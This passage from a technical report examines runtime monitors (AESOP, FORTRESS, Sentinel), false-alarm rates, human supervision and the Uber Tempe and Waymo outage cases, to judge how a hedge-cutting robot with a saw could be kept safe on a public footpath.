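Every fallback needs a trigger, and so far people have specified each trigger in advance, like the tilt of 15 degrees or the jump in the saw motor's current. The washing line tied to a branch sets off none of these triggers. To keep the robot from dragging the line across the path, a runtime monitor would have to raise an alarm before the cut, in a scene that nobody had specified in advance.

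How quickly the monitor must work depends on when the unfamiliar object appears. The washing line is already there when the robot arrives, so the monitor can spend several seconds checking the scene while the arm moves into place. If something unfamiliar appears while the chain is running, the monitor has to be about as fast as the person detector, because the chain takes another second to stop.

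Novelty alone is also a poor guide to danger, because many new things are harmless and a familiar walker can still be at risk.

### Where the robot's knowledge ends

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes a machine's operating limits from what its software has learned within them. Its example is a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating limits, while a rare European sign is inside them. The software may still not have learned the rare sign, because few training images showed it. The software can also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training.

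A slope sensor or a weather forecast can show that the robot on the footpath has left its operating limits. A person in a billowing rain cape is within those limits, because the council has allowed people on the path. But the detector may not have learned to recognise a person dressed this way, and no instrument on the robot measures whether it has. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to find such gaps while the robot works.

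A robot's inputs can also become unfamiliar when conditions change. Hodge and colleagues describe a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. This happened to the orchard robot when its camera moved closer to the trees, which changed how the spurs looked but not what they were. They also list faulty sensor mountings, more rain than the designers expected, and gaps in the training data where collecting examples would be too dangerous. A saw robot will always have such gaps, because nobody will put children beside a running chain to collect training images.

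### Four ways to compute an alarm

The most direct method measures how far a scene is from the scenes the robot already knows. A neural network turns each scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar scenes. The software stores the embeddings of familiar scenes and compares each new one, e, with all of them:

s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ runs over the stored embeddings, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. A higher score means a less familiar scene. Builders often set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the familiar scenes score below it, which causes false alarms on about 5% of ordinary scenes.

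Another method is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and measure how much their answers vary. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that a shape is a branch. The average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.35, which is a good reason not to cut. But if all five give a probability of 0.95 that a person's forearm is a branch, the deviation is zero and the method gives no warning. This can easily happen when the networks have learned from the same pictures. Running several networks also takes a lot of computing power.

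A monitor can also check the robot's plans instead of the scene. If the arm's planned approach to a branch switches from left to right and back to left, the software probably can't handle the situation. Finally, the monitor can use a general-purpose vision or language model to check a picture or description of the scene for anything odd. This method needs no stored scenes, but it may take seconds.

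### AESOP: a fast check and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines the distance check with a language model. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text, such as a list of objects and their positions. A small language model computes the text's embedding, and the software compares it with the stored embeddings. If this comparison flags the scene as unfamiliar, a larger language model reads the text and either dismisses the alarm or picks a fallback the builders prepared.

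A drone keeps flying while the larger model prepares its answer. AESOP's flight controller therefore plans a route to the goal and routes to the available fallbacks. The fallback routes all start with the same stretch, which lasts as long as the slowest answer might take. After an alarm, the drone follows this stretch, so every fallback that was available at the alarm is still available when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits.

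In 500 simulated flights, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. An earlier planner that ignored the waiting time did so in 23% of flights, and one that searched for a route only after detecting the danger did so in 15%. AESOP's 100% success rate shows that it could reach the chosen area, but not that the model chose well. A separate test of the model's judgement used written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a fallback. Sinha and colleagues call for more analysis of whether the model selects the right fallback.

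They also tried AESOP on a real drone over ground scattered with objects such as a football and a drill. The drone landed normally on a clear target and diverted when another drone occupied it. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned. These were staged demonstrations, but the team also timed the components, which matters for a robot with a saw.

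| Component | Average time | Distance a walker covers |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and small embedding model | 0.053 s | 8 cm |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 5 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 30 m |

The footpath robot cannot safely keep its chain running for three seconds while it waits for the language model's response. It would have to stop the chain as soon as the fast check raised an alarm and use the model only to decide whether to restart. It could also query the model before each cut, which would work for the washing line case.

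The language models in these tests are several generations old, so their error rates and response times are now mainly of historical interest. The approach of combining a quick alarm with slow reasoning has remained relevant for longer. A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers reversed the order and did the slow reasoning before the alarm.

### FORTRESS: fallbacks made on the spot

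AESOP can only choose from fallbacks that somebody prepared. FORTRESS, the system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), is designed to work out new ones. While the robot is working normally, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone that may have to land. A language model lists the kinds of danger to expect in such surroundings, for example "near human" or "high temperature".

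The software then compares the description of each location, w, with each danger, f, using their embeddings:

d(w, f) = 1 − cos(e_w, e_f)

A location counts as unsafe if this distance is below a threshold. The software sets the threshold so that the distances for most descriptions from past safe operation are above it. After an alarm, a planner searches for a route around the unsafe locations to one of the marked places. If it finds none, it tries another place.

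Marking places took about 6 s on average and listing dangers took 4 to 16 s, but the robot does both in advance. After the alarm, checking descriptions took 0.011 s and planning took 1.28 s. A walker covers about 2.1 m in those 1.3 s, so the footpath robot would still have to shut off the power before planning.

The comparison can detect a danger that depends on a combination of things. Ganai and colleagues recorded data with a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, where a ladder alone was harmless but the robot should keep away from a person on a ladder. The next table gives the results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe descriptions flagged and the share of safe descriptions passed.

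| Test data | FORTRESS, best embedding model | Best general model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenes for boats | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Written scenes for cars | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recordings from the ANYmal robot | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The advantage is large on the boat scenes and small on the real recordings. It also depends on picking the right embedding model. The model that scored 0.97 on the boat scenes scored 0.73 on the ANYmal data, and the best model on the ANYmal data scored only 0.72 on the boat scenes, so a builder would not have known in advance which to use. On the ANYmal data, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly, missed none but rejected 30% of the safe ones and took 2.7 s per answer. It may still be the better choice for a saw that has not started yet.

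In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and flew a safe route to a roof in more than 90% of trials. In the rest, every roof had something unsafe on it. The team also flew a real drone, but it was tracked by a motion-capture system, which a robot cutting a hedge on a public path would not have.

FORTRESS still needs a script, because people have to write its general strategies. It also treats unsafe zones as circles of fixed size, without adjusting them for wind or slippery ground. It helps a robot respond sensibly after something unusual is detected, but it relies on a separate monitor for the detection.

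The way it sets thresholds could cause trouble beside a path. If the robot's records of safe operation include many walkers, it will treat people as normal and tighten the threshold for "near human" until only unusually close matches count. The same adjustment is useful for "dense vegetation", which one language model listed as a danger for drones but which a pruning robot meets all day. Builders would have to exempt people from the adjustment and rely on the person detector to handle them.

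### Sentinel: watching the robot's own plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, monitor robots that learn movements by imitating people. The learned software, or *policy*, plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again from a new camera image. Consecutive plans overlap, so the monitor, called Sentinel, can compare what each of them contains for the same moments. Because the policy may have several good options, Sentinel draws a batch of possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two batches. It adds up these distances over the run:

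η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

An alarm follows if η exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends the video so far, the task and the time limit to a vision-language model, which classifies the run as normal or failing.

The tests suggest that detecting unfamiliarity is quite different from detecting failure. In a simulated task, two robots had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training, and they succeeded in 41% of the runs. Monitors that compared images with familiar ones flagged every run, including the successes. The plan check caught 99% of the failures and let 93% of the successes pass. But it caught only 44% of failures in which the robots confidently did the wrong thing. Adding the vision-language model raised this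 to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

In tests on a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of the ten successful ones. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). The alarm came an average of 9.6 s into the run, which is long enough for a person to walk 15 m.

Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes this work, describes the monitors as detecting "impending failures". The original paper states more carefully that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. The difference hardly matters for a robot moving a chair, but a robot with a saw may already have injured someone by the time the failure is visible.

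The footpath robot would need to reset the sum before each cut, because a sum of positive distances eventually passes any threshold if the robot works long enough. Even with resets, Sentinel would probably not detect the danger to the woman's forearm in time. If the robot has mistaken her forearm for a branch, its plans can stay consistent as it approaches, and the vision-language model in these tests took 14 s on average to answer.

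### False alarms

Suppose the footpath robot's monitor checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. At 3,600 checks an hour, that is 3.6 false alarms an hour. If an unfamiliar situation comes up once in 100 hours, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms for each one. Even if it never misses an unfamiliar situation, only about 0.3% of its alarms are real.

The published monitors are much further from this target than their accuracy figures suggest. AESOP's fast check had a false-alarm rate of 5% in simulated driving, which would mean 180 false alarms an hour at one check a second. The rate also depends on whether the monitor's stored data covers the place, and a council robot gets to a new stretch of hedge every day. When Sinha and colleagues removed the routes that had anomalies from the stored data, making those routes new to the monitor, the false-alarm rate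 of a version that computed embeddings directly from images rose from 5% to 57%. The rate of the best version that worked from text descriptions rose to 19%.

Sentinel's 5% false alarm rate covers a whole successful run rather than a single check. If each cut is one run and the robot makes 60 cuts an hour, the plan check alone would raise up to about three false alarms an hour.

One remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms at successive checks were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. But false alarms tend to persist because their cause is often still present at the next check, a second later. In one test of the kiwifruit robot, a single rubbish bin caused almost all of them. The last column therefore assumes that false alarms begin 3.6 times an hour and that each has a 50% chance of continuing at every further check. All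 values are illustrative.

| Alarms in a row | Added delay | Distance needed for a walker, robot parked | False alarms per real situation, if independent | False alarms per real situation, if half persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 4.7 m | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 1 s | 6.3 m | 0.36 | 180 |
| 3 | 2 s | 7.9 m | 0.0004 | 90 |

A single extra second solves the problem if errors are independent, but if they persist, two extra seconds still leave 90 false alarms for each real situation, and the robot needs to see 3.2 m further. Requiring several alarms also causes some missed detections. A monitor that detects a strange object in 90% of checks has only a 73% chance of detecting it in all of the first three. Checking ten times a second would shorten the delay for three alarms to 0.2 s, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so their errors are even less independent.

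A language model can also filter the alarms. If GPT-4 performed as well on the footpath as it did in the AESOP test, it would dismiss nine in ten false alarms and keep 89% of the real ones, leaving about 40 false alarms for each real one. That is a better ratio than the robot would get by requiring three alarms in a row if half of the false ones persist, but the language model takes longer to respond.

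The robot's response to an alarm matters more than either filter. If each false alarm only pauses the saw for 5 s, 3.6 false alarms an hour add up to 18 s, which a council would hardly notice. If each one calls a supervisor, the supervisor will soon expect every alarm to be false. It therefore makes sense to stop the chain at the first alarm and call a person only if the alarm persists or the language model can't explain it. However, the pause is a minor delay only between cuts, because stopping halfway through one can leave a branch hanging.

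### Common sense or shared blind spots

Researchers disagree about how much general-purpose models can help. Sinha and colleagues argue that these models have learned from so much of the internet that they can respond to a new situation much as a sensible human operator would. For example, engineers would not have to list washing lines as a hazard, because a language model's training data already includes descriptions of them. Ganai and colleagues add that dangerous scenes differ endlessly in detail but mostly fall into a limited number of broad types. If they are right, the heavy-tail argument is much weaker, because a monitor could cover thousands of rare situations by checking for a few dozen types of danger.

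They have some evidence for this. When they asked language models for more types of danger for a drone, up to 50, detection generally improved and then levelled off. The test shows that the models can recognise dangers described in writing, but it didn't check whether a robot's camera and software would produce the right descriptions.

Sceptics focus on that step. A monitor is limited by its own training, and if it depends on the robot's object detector, the detector's mistakes affect it too. AESOP's simulated driving test included scenes such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. The best text-based check was 94% accurate when the team corrected the object detector's errors by hand, but only 70% accurate with the detector's raw output. Part of the loss came from the simulator, whose artificial images confused a detector trained on real ones, so the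 gap might be smaller on a road, though perhaps not behind a hedge, where leaves hide much of what the detector needs to see.

In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned software that predicts the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that components with shared data and internal representations can fail together. They add that a model is useful for evaluating a system only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about backup parts that share software, calibration or a power supply.

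The earlier invented figures show how much this dependence can weaken a monitor. The crudest version of the footpath robot responded dangerously to ten ordinary encounters a year. A monitor that independently catches 90% of these errors leaves one a year. If half of the errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as leaves in front of both cameras, it catches 90% of the other half, or 45% of the total, and leaves 5.5 a year.

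A general-purpose model should help most with situations that nobody thought of. A washing line is plainly visible, and a model that receives a good picture of it has a fair chance of connecting it with the branch. A forearm behind leaves is harder to catch, even though everybody knew that people hold branches aside. If the detector outputs "branch", the language model receives an ordinary description of a hedge. Giving the model its own camera image means it no longer depends on the detector, but the leaves could still hide the forearm from the camera.

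None of the three main papers reports a field trial among members of the public. Their evidence comes from the following tests.

| System | Simulation or written scenes | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Written scenes, 500 drone flights, driving scenes | Staged landings of a small drone |
| FORTRESS | Written scenes, drone flights over a city | Recordings from a robot in a room under construction, and drone flights with motion capture |
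| Sentinel | Three tasks with robot arms or simple objects | 20 runs of a robot pushing a chair |

The physical tests show that the software can run on a real robot. They give little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms over months of work, or how often it would detect things the researchers had not placed there. A long trial on a real path could measure both, but someone would have to review the recordings to find the unfamiliar situations that the monitor missed.

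## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

When a monitor raises an alarm that the robot's software can't explain, the robot has to call a human supervisor. Almost anyone who saw a washing line tied to a branch would know not to cut the branch. But the supervisor has to be looking at the right place at the right moment, and how often that happens depends on how the builders and the council divide the work between supervisor and robot.

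### Four ways to involve a person

A supervisor is most closely involved when they operate the tool themselves, as JR East's operator does. The work then stops if their attention drifts. They would probably notice the washing line, and also the forearm if leaves didn't hide it. But their view is narrow, and while concentrating on a branch through a camera they may not notice a cyclist coming from the other side.

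A person can also approve each cut and leave the movement to the software, as the pilot of the Canterbury drone does. The person can reject a wrong target before the saw reaches it, but can judge only what the picture showed at the time. If the cut takes four seconds, a walker can arrive after the approval. Approval also becomes a habit as the software improves. In the orchard trial by You and colleagues, three in four proposed cuts were wrong, so people had good reason to check each one closely. If one in 1,000 were wrong and the footpath robot made 60 cuts an hour, the person would see a wrong one about every 17 hours.

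Someone on site with a stop button has the best view of the surroundings. They can see along the path, hear a bicycle bell and speak to a walker. They can't see the software's plan, so they can't tell whether the robot's arm is moving towards a branch or a person's forearm until it gets close. A slow approach helps by giving them time to see where the tool is going. The orchard shears approach at 3 cm per second, so the last 30 cm take ten seconds, which is long enough for an attentive person.

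Finally, one remote person can answer questions from many robots. This arrangement costs the least per robot but protects least against misrecognition, because a robot that classifies a forearm as a branch with high confidence doesn't send a question.

The next table compares the arrangements for the four ways the footpath robot could deviate from its planned behaviour. The entries are untested judgements based on what each person can see and when.

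| What the person does | Washing line on the branch | Cyclist faster than the robot assumes | Slide on wet leaves while braking | Forearm taken for a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the tool | Likely to catch it | Only if a camera covers the path and they look | Can avoid it by driving slowly | Likely, unless leaves hide the arm |
| Approves each cut | Likely to catch it | No, if the cyclist appears after approval | No | Likely, unless leaves hide the arm |
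| Watches on site | If they look at the branch | Only with a long view of the path | Rarely in time | If they can see the woman |
| Serves many robots remotely | Only if the robot asks | No | No | No |

### The time a person has

Suppose a walker comes into view 8 m from the parked footpath robot. Subtracting the arm's 2.0 m reach and the 0.3 m position error leaves 5.7 m, which the walker covers in 3.6 s. The chain takes 1.0 s to stop, so a supervisor has about 2.6 s to notice the walker, decide and get the stop signal to the robot. If the robot is driving towards the walker, the supervisor has only about 1.5 s.

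A remote supervisor also sees events late. Nguyen and Chosa (2026), in *Latency characterization in real-time robot supervision via network camera system*, measured a total delay of 1.06 to 2.48 s in a robot system supervised through a network camera. The time between the camera capturing an image and the host computer receiving it made up 88.6% of the delay. The rest took roughly 0.1 to 0.3 s, so a faster stop button would hardly shorten the delay.

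| Person approaching a parked robot from 8 m | Time until the saw can reach them | Left after the chain's run-down | Left for a remote supervisor after the measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.6 m/s | 3.6 s | 2.6 s | 0.1 to 1.5 s |
| Running child, 3.0 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.9 s | None |
| Cyclist, 6.0 m/s | Just under 1 s | None | None |

People are slower than the last column allows. For a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Nunoo (2025) timed 20 people supervising a simulated crop sprayer. The screen showed the sprayer's speed, tank levels, flow rates, boom height and nozzles, and an indicator turned red when something went wrong. In one trial, participants also had video of the left and right booms. Each trial lasted about ten minutes and included eight faults, such as a clogged nozzle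 or a low tank.

On average, participants took 3.0 s to respond with the extra video and 2.9 s without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the thesis concludes that video made responses faster. Video did make people more accurate. They correctly identified 94% of the faults with it and 79% without it.

With Nunoo's 3.0 s added to the link delay, the robot receives the stop command after 4.1 to 5.5 s. For the chain to stop in time, the walker would have to come into view 10.4 to 12.7 m away. The robot's own detector takes half a second, so the walker would have to come into view 4.7 m away.

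The 3.0 s could be too high or too low an estimate for a footpath. Pressing one stop button is simpler than finding a fault on a screen, and a person walking into the picture may be easier to notice than a tank indicator. But Nunoo's participants knew that something would go wrong about every 75 seconds, and they watched for only ten minutes at a time. None of them had farming experience, and they watched recorded video, so they did not have to deal with dropped connections.

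The form of the warning also affects how quickly people respond. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025) tested 25 people with another simulated sprayer. In a quiet room, people responded faster to a visual warning paired with vibration than to one paired with sound. With tractor noise playing, the two did equally well. A council office is quiet, so a vibrating wristband might save a little time there, but it would not make the supervisor's picture any more current.

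A supervisor is more useful while bystanders are still far away, because there is time to think. Someone on site who sees a family with a pushchair come through a gate 50 m away has almost half a minute before the chain must be stopped. They can also guess what people will do next, for example that the child running ahead will want to look at the machine. A supervisor therefore adds more by stopping the saw early on a hunch than by trying to react faster than the robot, but this requires them to keep watching when nothing is wrong.

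### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are bad at supervising automated systems. It discusses chemical plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with anything abnormal. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that designers could not work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

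The supervisor handles whatever the script doesn't cover. Bainbridge observes that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so plants expect operators to fill the gaps, yet train them to follow instructions. Training can't simulate unknown faults either, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and giving people practice at solving problems with the information they have.

A supervisor's most immediate difficulty is staying attentive. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking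 a system that has worked well for a long time.

Supervisors who once pruned by hand or by remote control also gradually lose the skill after months of watching. They lack a sense of what the machine has just been doing, too. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. A remote supervisor who switches to a robot that is halfway through cutting a branch may have only a few seconds to do so.

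A supervisor beside a footpath has more to watch than one at a control panel, since ten people an hour pass the hypothetical robot. But if the robot responds dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, the supervisor must catch a failure that happens about once in 1,000 hours, after watching 9,999 people pass safely. Improving the robot makes these failures rarer and therefore harder for a person to catch.

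### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

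Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers sometimes met people crossing away from a marked crossing, and Uber trained them for it. The software could recognise pedestrians but had no provision for them crossing there. Uber had thus foreseen the situation and left it to the safety driver, which is the division of work Bainbridge had warned about.

| Time before impact | Car | Safety driver |
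|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Classification changes between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for 1 s | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
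| 0.02 s | Still at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently and to give the driver time to take over. But the car gave no signal when the pause began, and alerted the driver only a fifth of a second before the impact.

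The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous loop, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 s on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect and respond to the woman, about as long as the footpath supervisor has to detect and respond to a walker.

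The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's management as a contributing factor. About five months before the collision, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. That employee had taken notes and could also have spotted a hazard. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Tests and simulations suggested that this system would have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

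Human-factors consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the driver as the cause. He argues that her loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs of the route, and that calling it "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. The investigators nearly concede this, writing that humans are "very poor at this task" and are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

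Green is right about vigilance, but that doesn't fully explain the phone use, because streaming a video is a decision, and the second employee might have discouraged it. For a council planning its supervision, though, assigning blame matters less than predicting what the supervisor will do. The council should assume that the supervisor will sometimes look away, for whatever reason, and check what the robot does then.

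Uber later put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. That is still eight times Bainbridge's half hour, though a driver has more to look at than a plant operator. Uber also added a camera that warns the driver and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It phased out the pause and kept Volvo's braking switched on, two changes that protect a pedestrian even when the driver looks away.

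### One supervisor, ten robots

The cheapest arrangement has a different weakness, which is that robots may have to wait for help. Suppose one remote supervisor serves ten footpath robots, and each robot needs help twice an hour, for an average of two minutes each time. The supervisor then handles 20 requests an hour, which take 40 minutes, or 67% of the time.

This sounds comfortable, but requests don't arrive neatly one after another. If they arrive at random and vary in length in the usual way that queueing models assume, the mean wait before the supervisor responds is

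W = ρs / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and s is the mean length of a request. With ρ = 0.67 and s = 2 minutes, the wait averages 4 minutes. About one request in eight waits longer than ten minutes. If every request took exactly two minutes, the mean wait would fall to 2 minutes.

Now suppose a storm doubles the number of requests, because branches are down and everything is moving. All values in the table are illustrative.

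| Robots per supervisor | Busy, normal day | Mean wait | Busy, storm | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.5 min | 40% | 1.3 min |
| 5 | 33% | 1 min | 67% | 4 min |
| 7 | 47% | 1.8 min | 93% | 28 min |
| 10 | 67% | 4 min | 133% | Grows without end |

With ten robots, 40 requests an hour arrive and the supervisor can handle 30, so the backlog grows by ten an hour while the storm lasts.

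The formula assumes that requests keep coming no matter how many are already waiting. But if each of the ten robots stops work until it gets an answer, the queue can never exceed ten. A version of the model that allows for this gives a mean wait of about five minutes in the storm, with about three robots standing still at any time. This limit reduces waits in a small fleet but hardly helps a fleet of hundreds, where far more requests can pile up before it takes effect.

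The queue also limits how much time the supervisor has to watch the robots. On a normal day with ten robots, the supervisor has 20 free minutes an hour, or two minutes per robot. When a walker approaches one of the robots, the chance that the supervisor is watching that robot is about 3%. If the robots' monitors also sent every false alarm to the supervisor, handling the alarms would take up those two minutes.

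Research on farm fleets has mostly focused on keeping the robots productive. *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (2022) describes a simulated control centre where one person watches a fleet and sounds signal which robots need help. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) simulates a supervisor who travels across a farm to rescue stuck robots. It compares rules for choosing which robot to help next, such as the closest one or the one with the furthest still to go. It judges each rule by how soon the fleet finishes and how long the supervisor is away from the control centre. For robots with saws, the obvious rule would be to help first wherever someone could get hurt.

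### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go. The staff send guidance but don't drive the car.

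According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its ride service, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars are programmed to wait for an answer, so some stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

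The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but if only 829 were in the area, that can't be right, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

The authority reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo had earlier told the commission of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

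Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outsiders at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their remote staff. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered this and two other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered.

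Waymo's account is consistent with an overloaded queue of requests. Koopman had told Fortune (2025) within days that the incident looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software. But the account is the company's own, and it omits the number of requests and the response times. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote operator.

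A dark traffic light is an easily foreseeable hazard. "This is not an edge case," said Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, because California often loses power. The cars were programmed to handle dark signals, and their response was correct for one or a few, but more cars requested confirmation at once than had been assumed. Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The rule made each car safer on its own, but once there were hundreds of cars it helped to block an ambulance.

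Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The cars then have more information and send fewer requests. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a product director told the hearing the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals in a regional outage. Waymo also told the city that it now sorts operational problems by priority.

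The main fix therefore removes a human check. This is reasonable if remote staff nearly always confirmed what the car had already planned, but less reassuring if they sometimes prevented a mistake. Waymo's account of the outage does not include a figure for how often they did.

### Ratio, waiting and the link

A council can't set the number of robots per supervisor until it has decided what the supervisor is for. If the job is to answer questions, the calculation above suggests about five of the hypothetical robots per supervisor, because the wait during a storm is still tolerable at that number. If the job is to protect people whom the robot fails to detect, each robot needs at least its own supervisor on site, and even that supervisor will miss some of them. The law may also set duties for supervisors, but a legal duty to watch doesn't help a person stay attentive for longer.

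The council can also reduce the demand by keeping half the robots in the depot when the forecast is bad, before a queue forms. Unlike a taxi service, hedge cutting can be suspended during a storm without stranding passengers. The council should also watch for causes that affect every robot at once, such as a software update or the first day of leaf fall, because the formula assumes that the robots get into difficulty independently.

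What a robot does while it waits for help matters more than how long it waits. Smith argues that a driverless car that just pauses in a live traffic lane until help comes arguably shouldn't be classified as highly automated. By the same standard, the footpath robot should ask for help before it starts a cut, with the chain stopped, the arm folded and the base off the path. It can then wait an hour without endangering anyone. Supervisors should first answer requests from robots holding a half-cut branch, and the gripper must be able to hold that branch for longer than the longest likely wait.

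The supervisor's answer can also be out of date. If the supervisor sees an empty path in a picture that is 2.5 s old, a walker may already be 4 m closer. The supervisor's approval should therefore let the robot restart only if its own sensors find the area clear at the moment the chain starts, and a remote person should not be able to override those sensors.

Some robots already in use depend heavily on the wireless connection to their operator. *Safety*, a manual from the outdoor robot maker Clearpath Robotics, warns that the company's navigation software keeps driving the robot if the Wi-Fi fails, and that the operator may then be unable to stop it from the web page. The company tells users to have a trained operator watch the robot at all times with a separate wireless emergency stop. This arrangement may be acceptable for a research vehicle with an expert beside it.

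A robot with a saw should stop cutting by default when it loses contact with its supervisor. The supervisor's console can send a short signal several times a second, and the robot can stop its chain whenever the signal has been missing for half a second. If the connection drops ten times an hour and each drop pauses the saw for five seconds, the robot loses less than a minute of work each hour. Stopping partway through a cut is more awkward, whatever the cause, so the robot should also check the connection before it starts each cut.

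The robot must be able to stop itself for a nearby person, a tilting base or a jammed saw without a connection. It also needs a red stop button that any passer-by can press and that works without a connection. Bainbridge's general rule is that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable. A council whose robot can't stop itself in time for a running child should keep the saw off while children can reach it, because hiring someone to watch a screen won't make up for that.

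## Keeping bystanders out of reach

Keeping the saw off whenever children could reach it is practical only if the council can control who comes near. A footpath is open to anyone, whereas a grower can lock a gate and train everyone who has a key.

### Why passers-by are harder to protect

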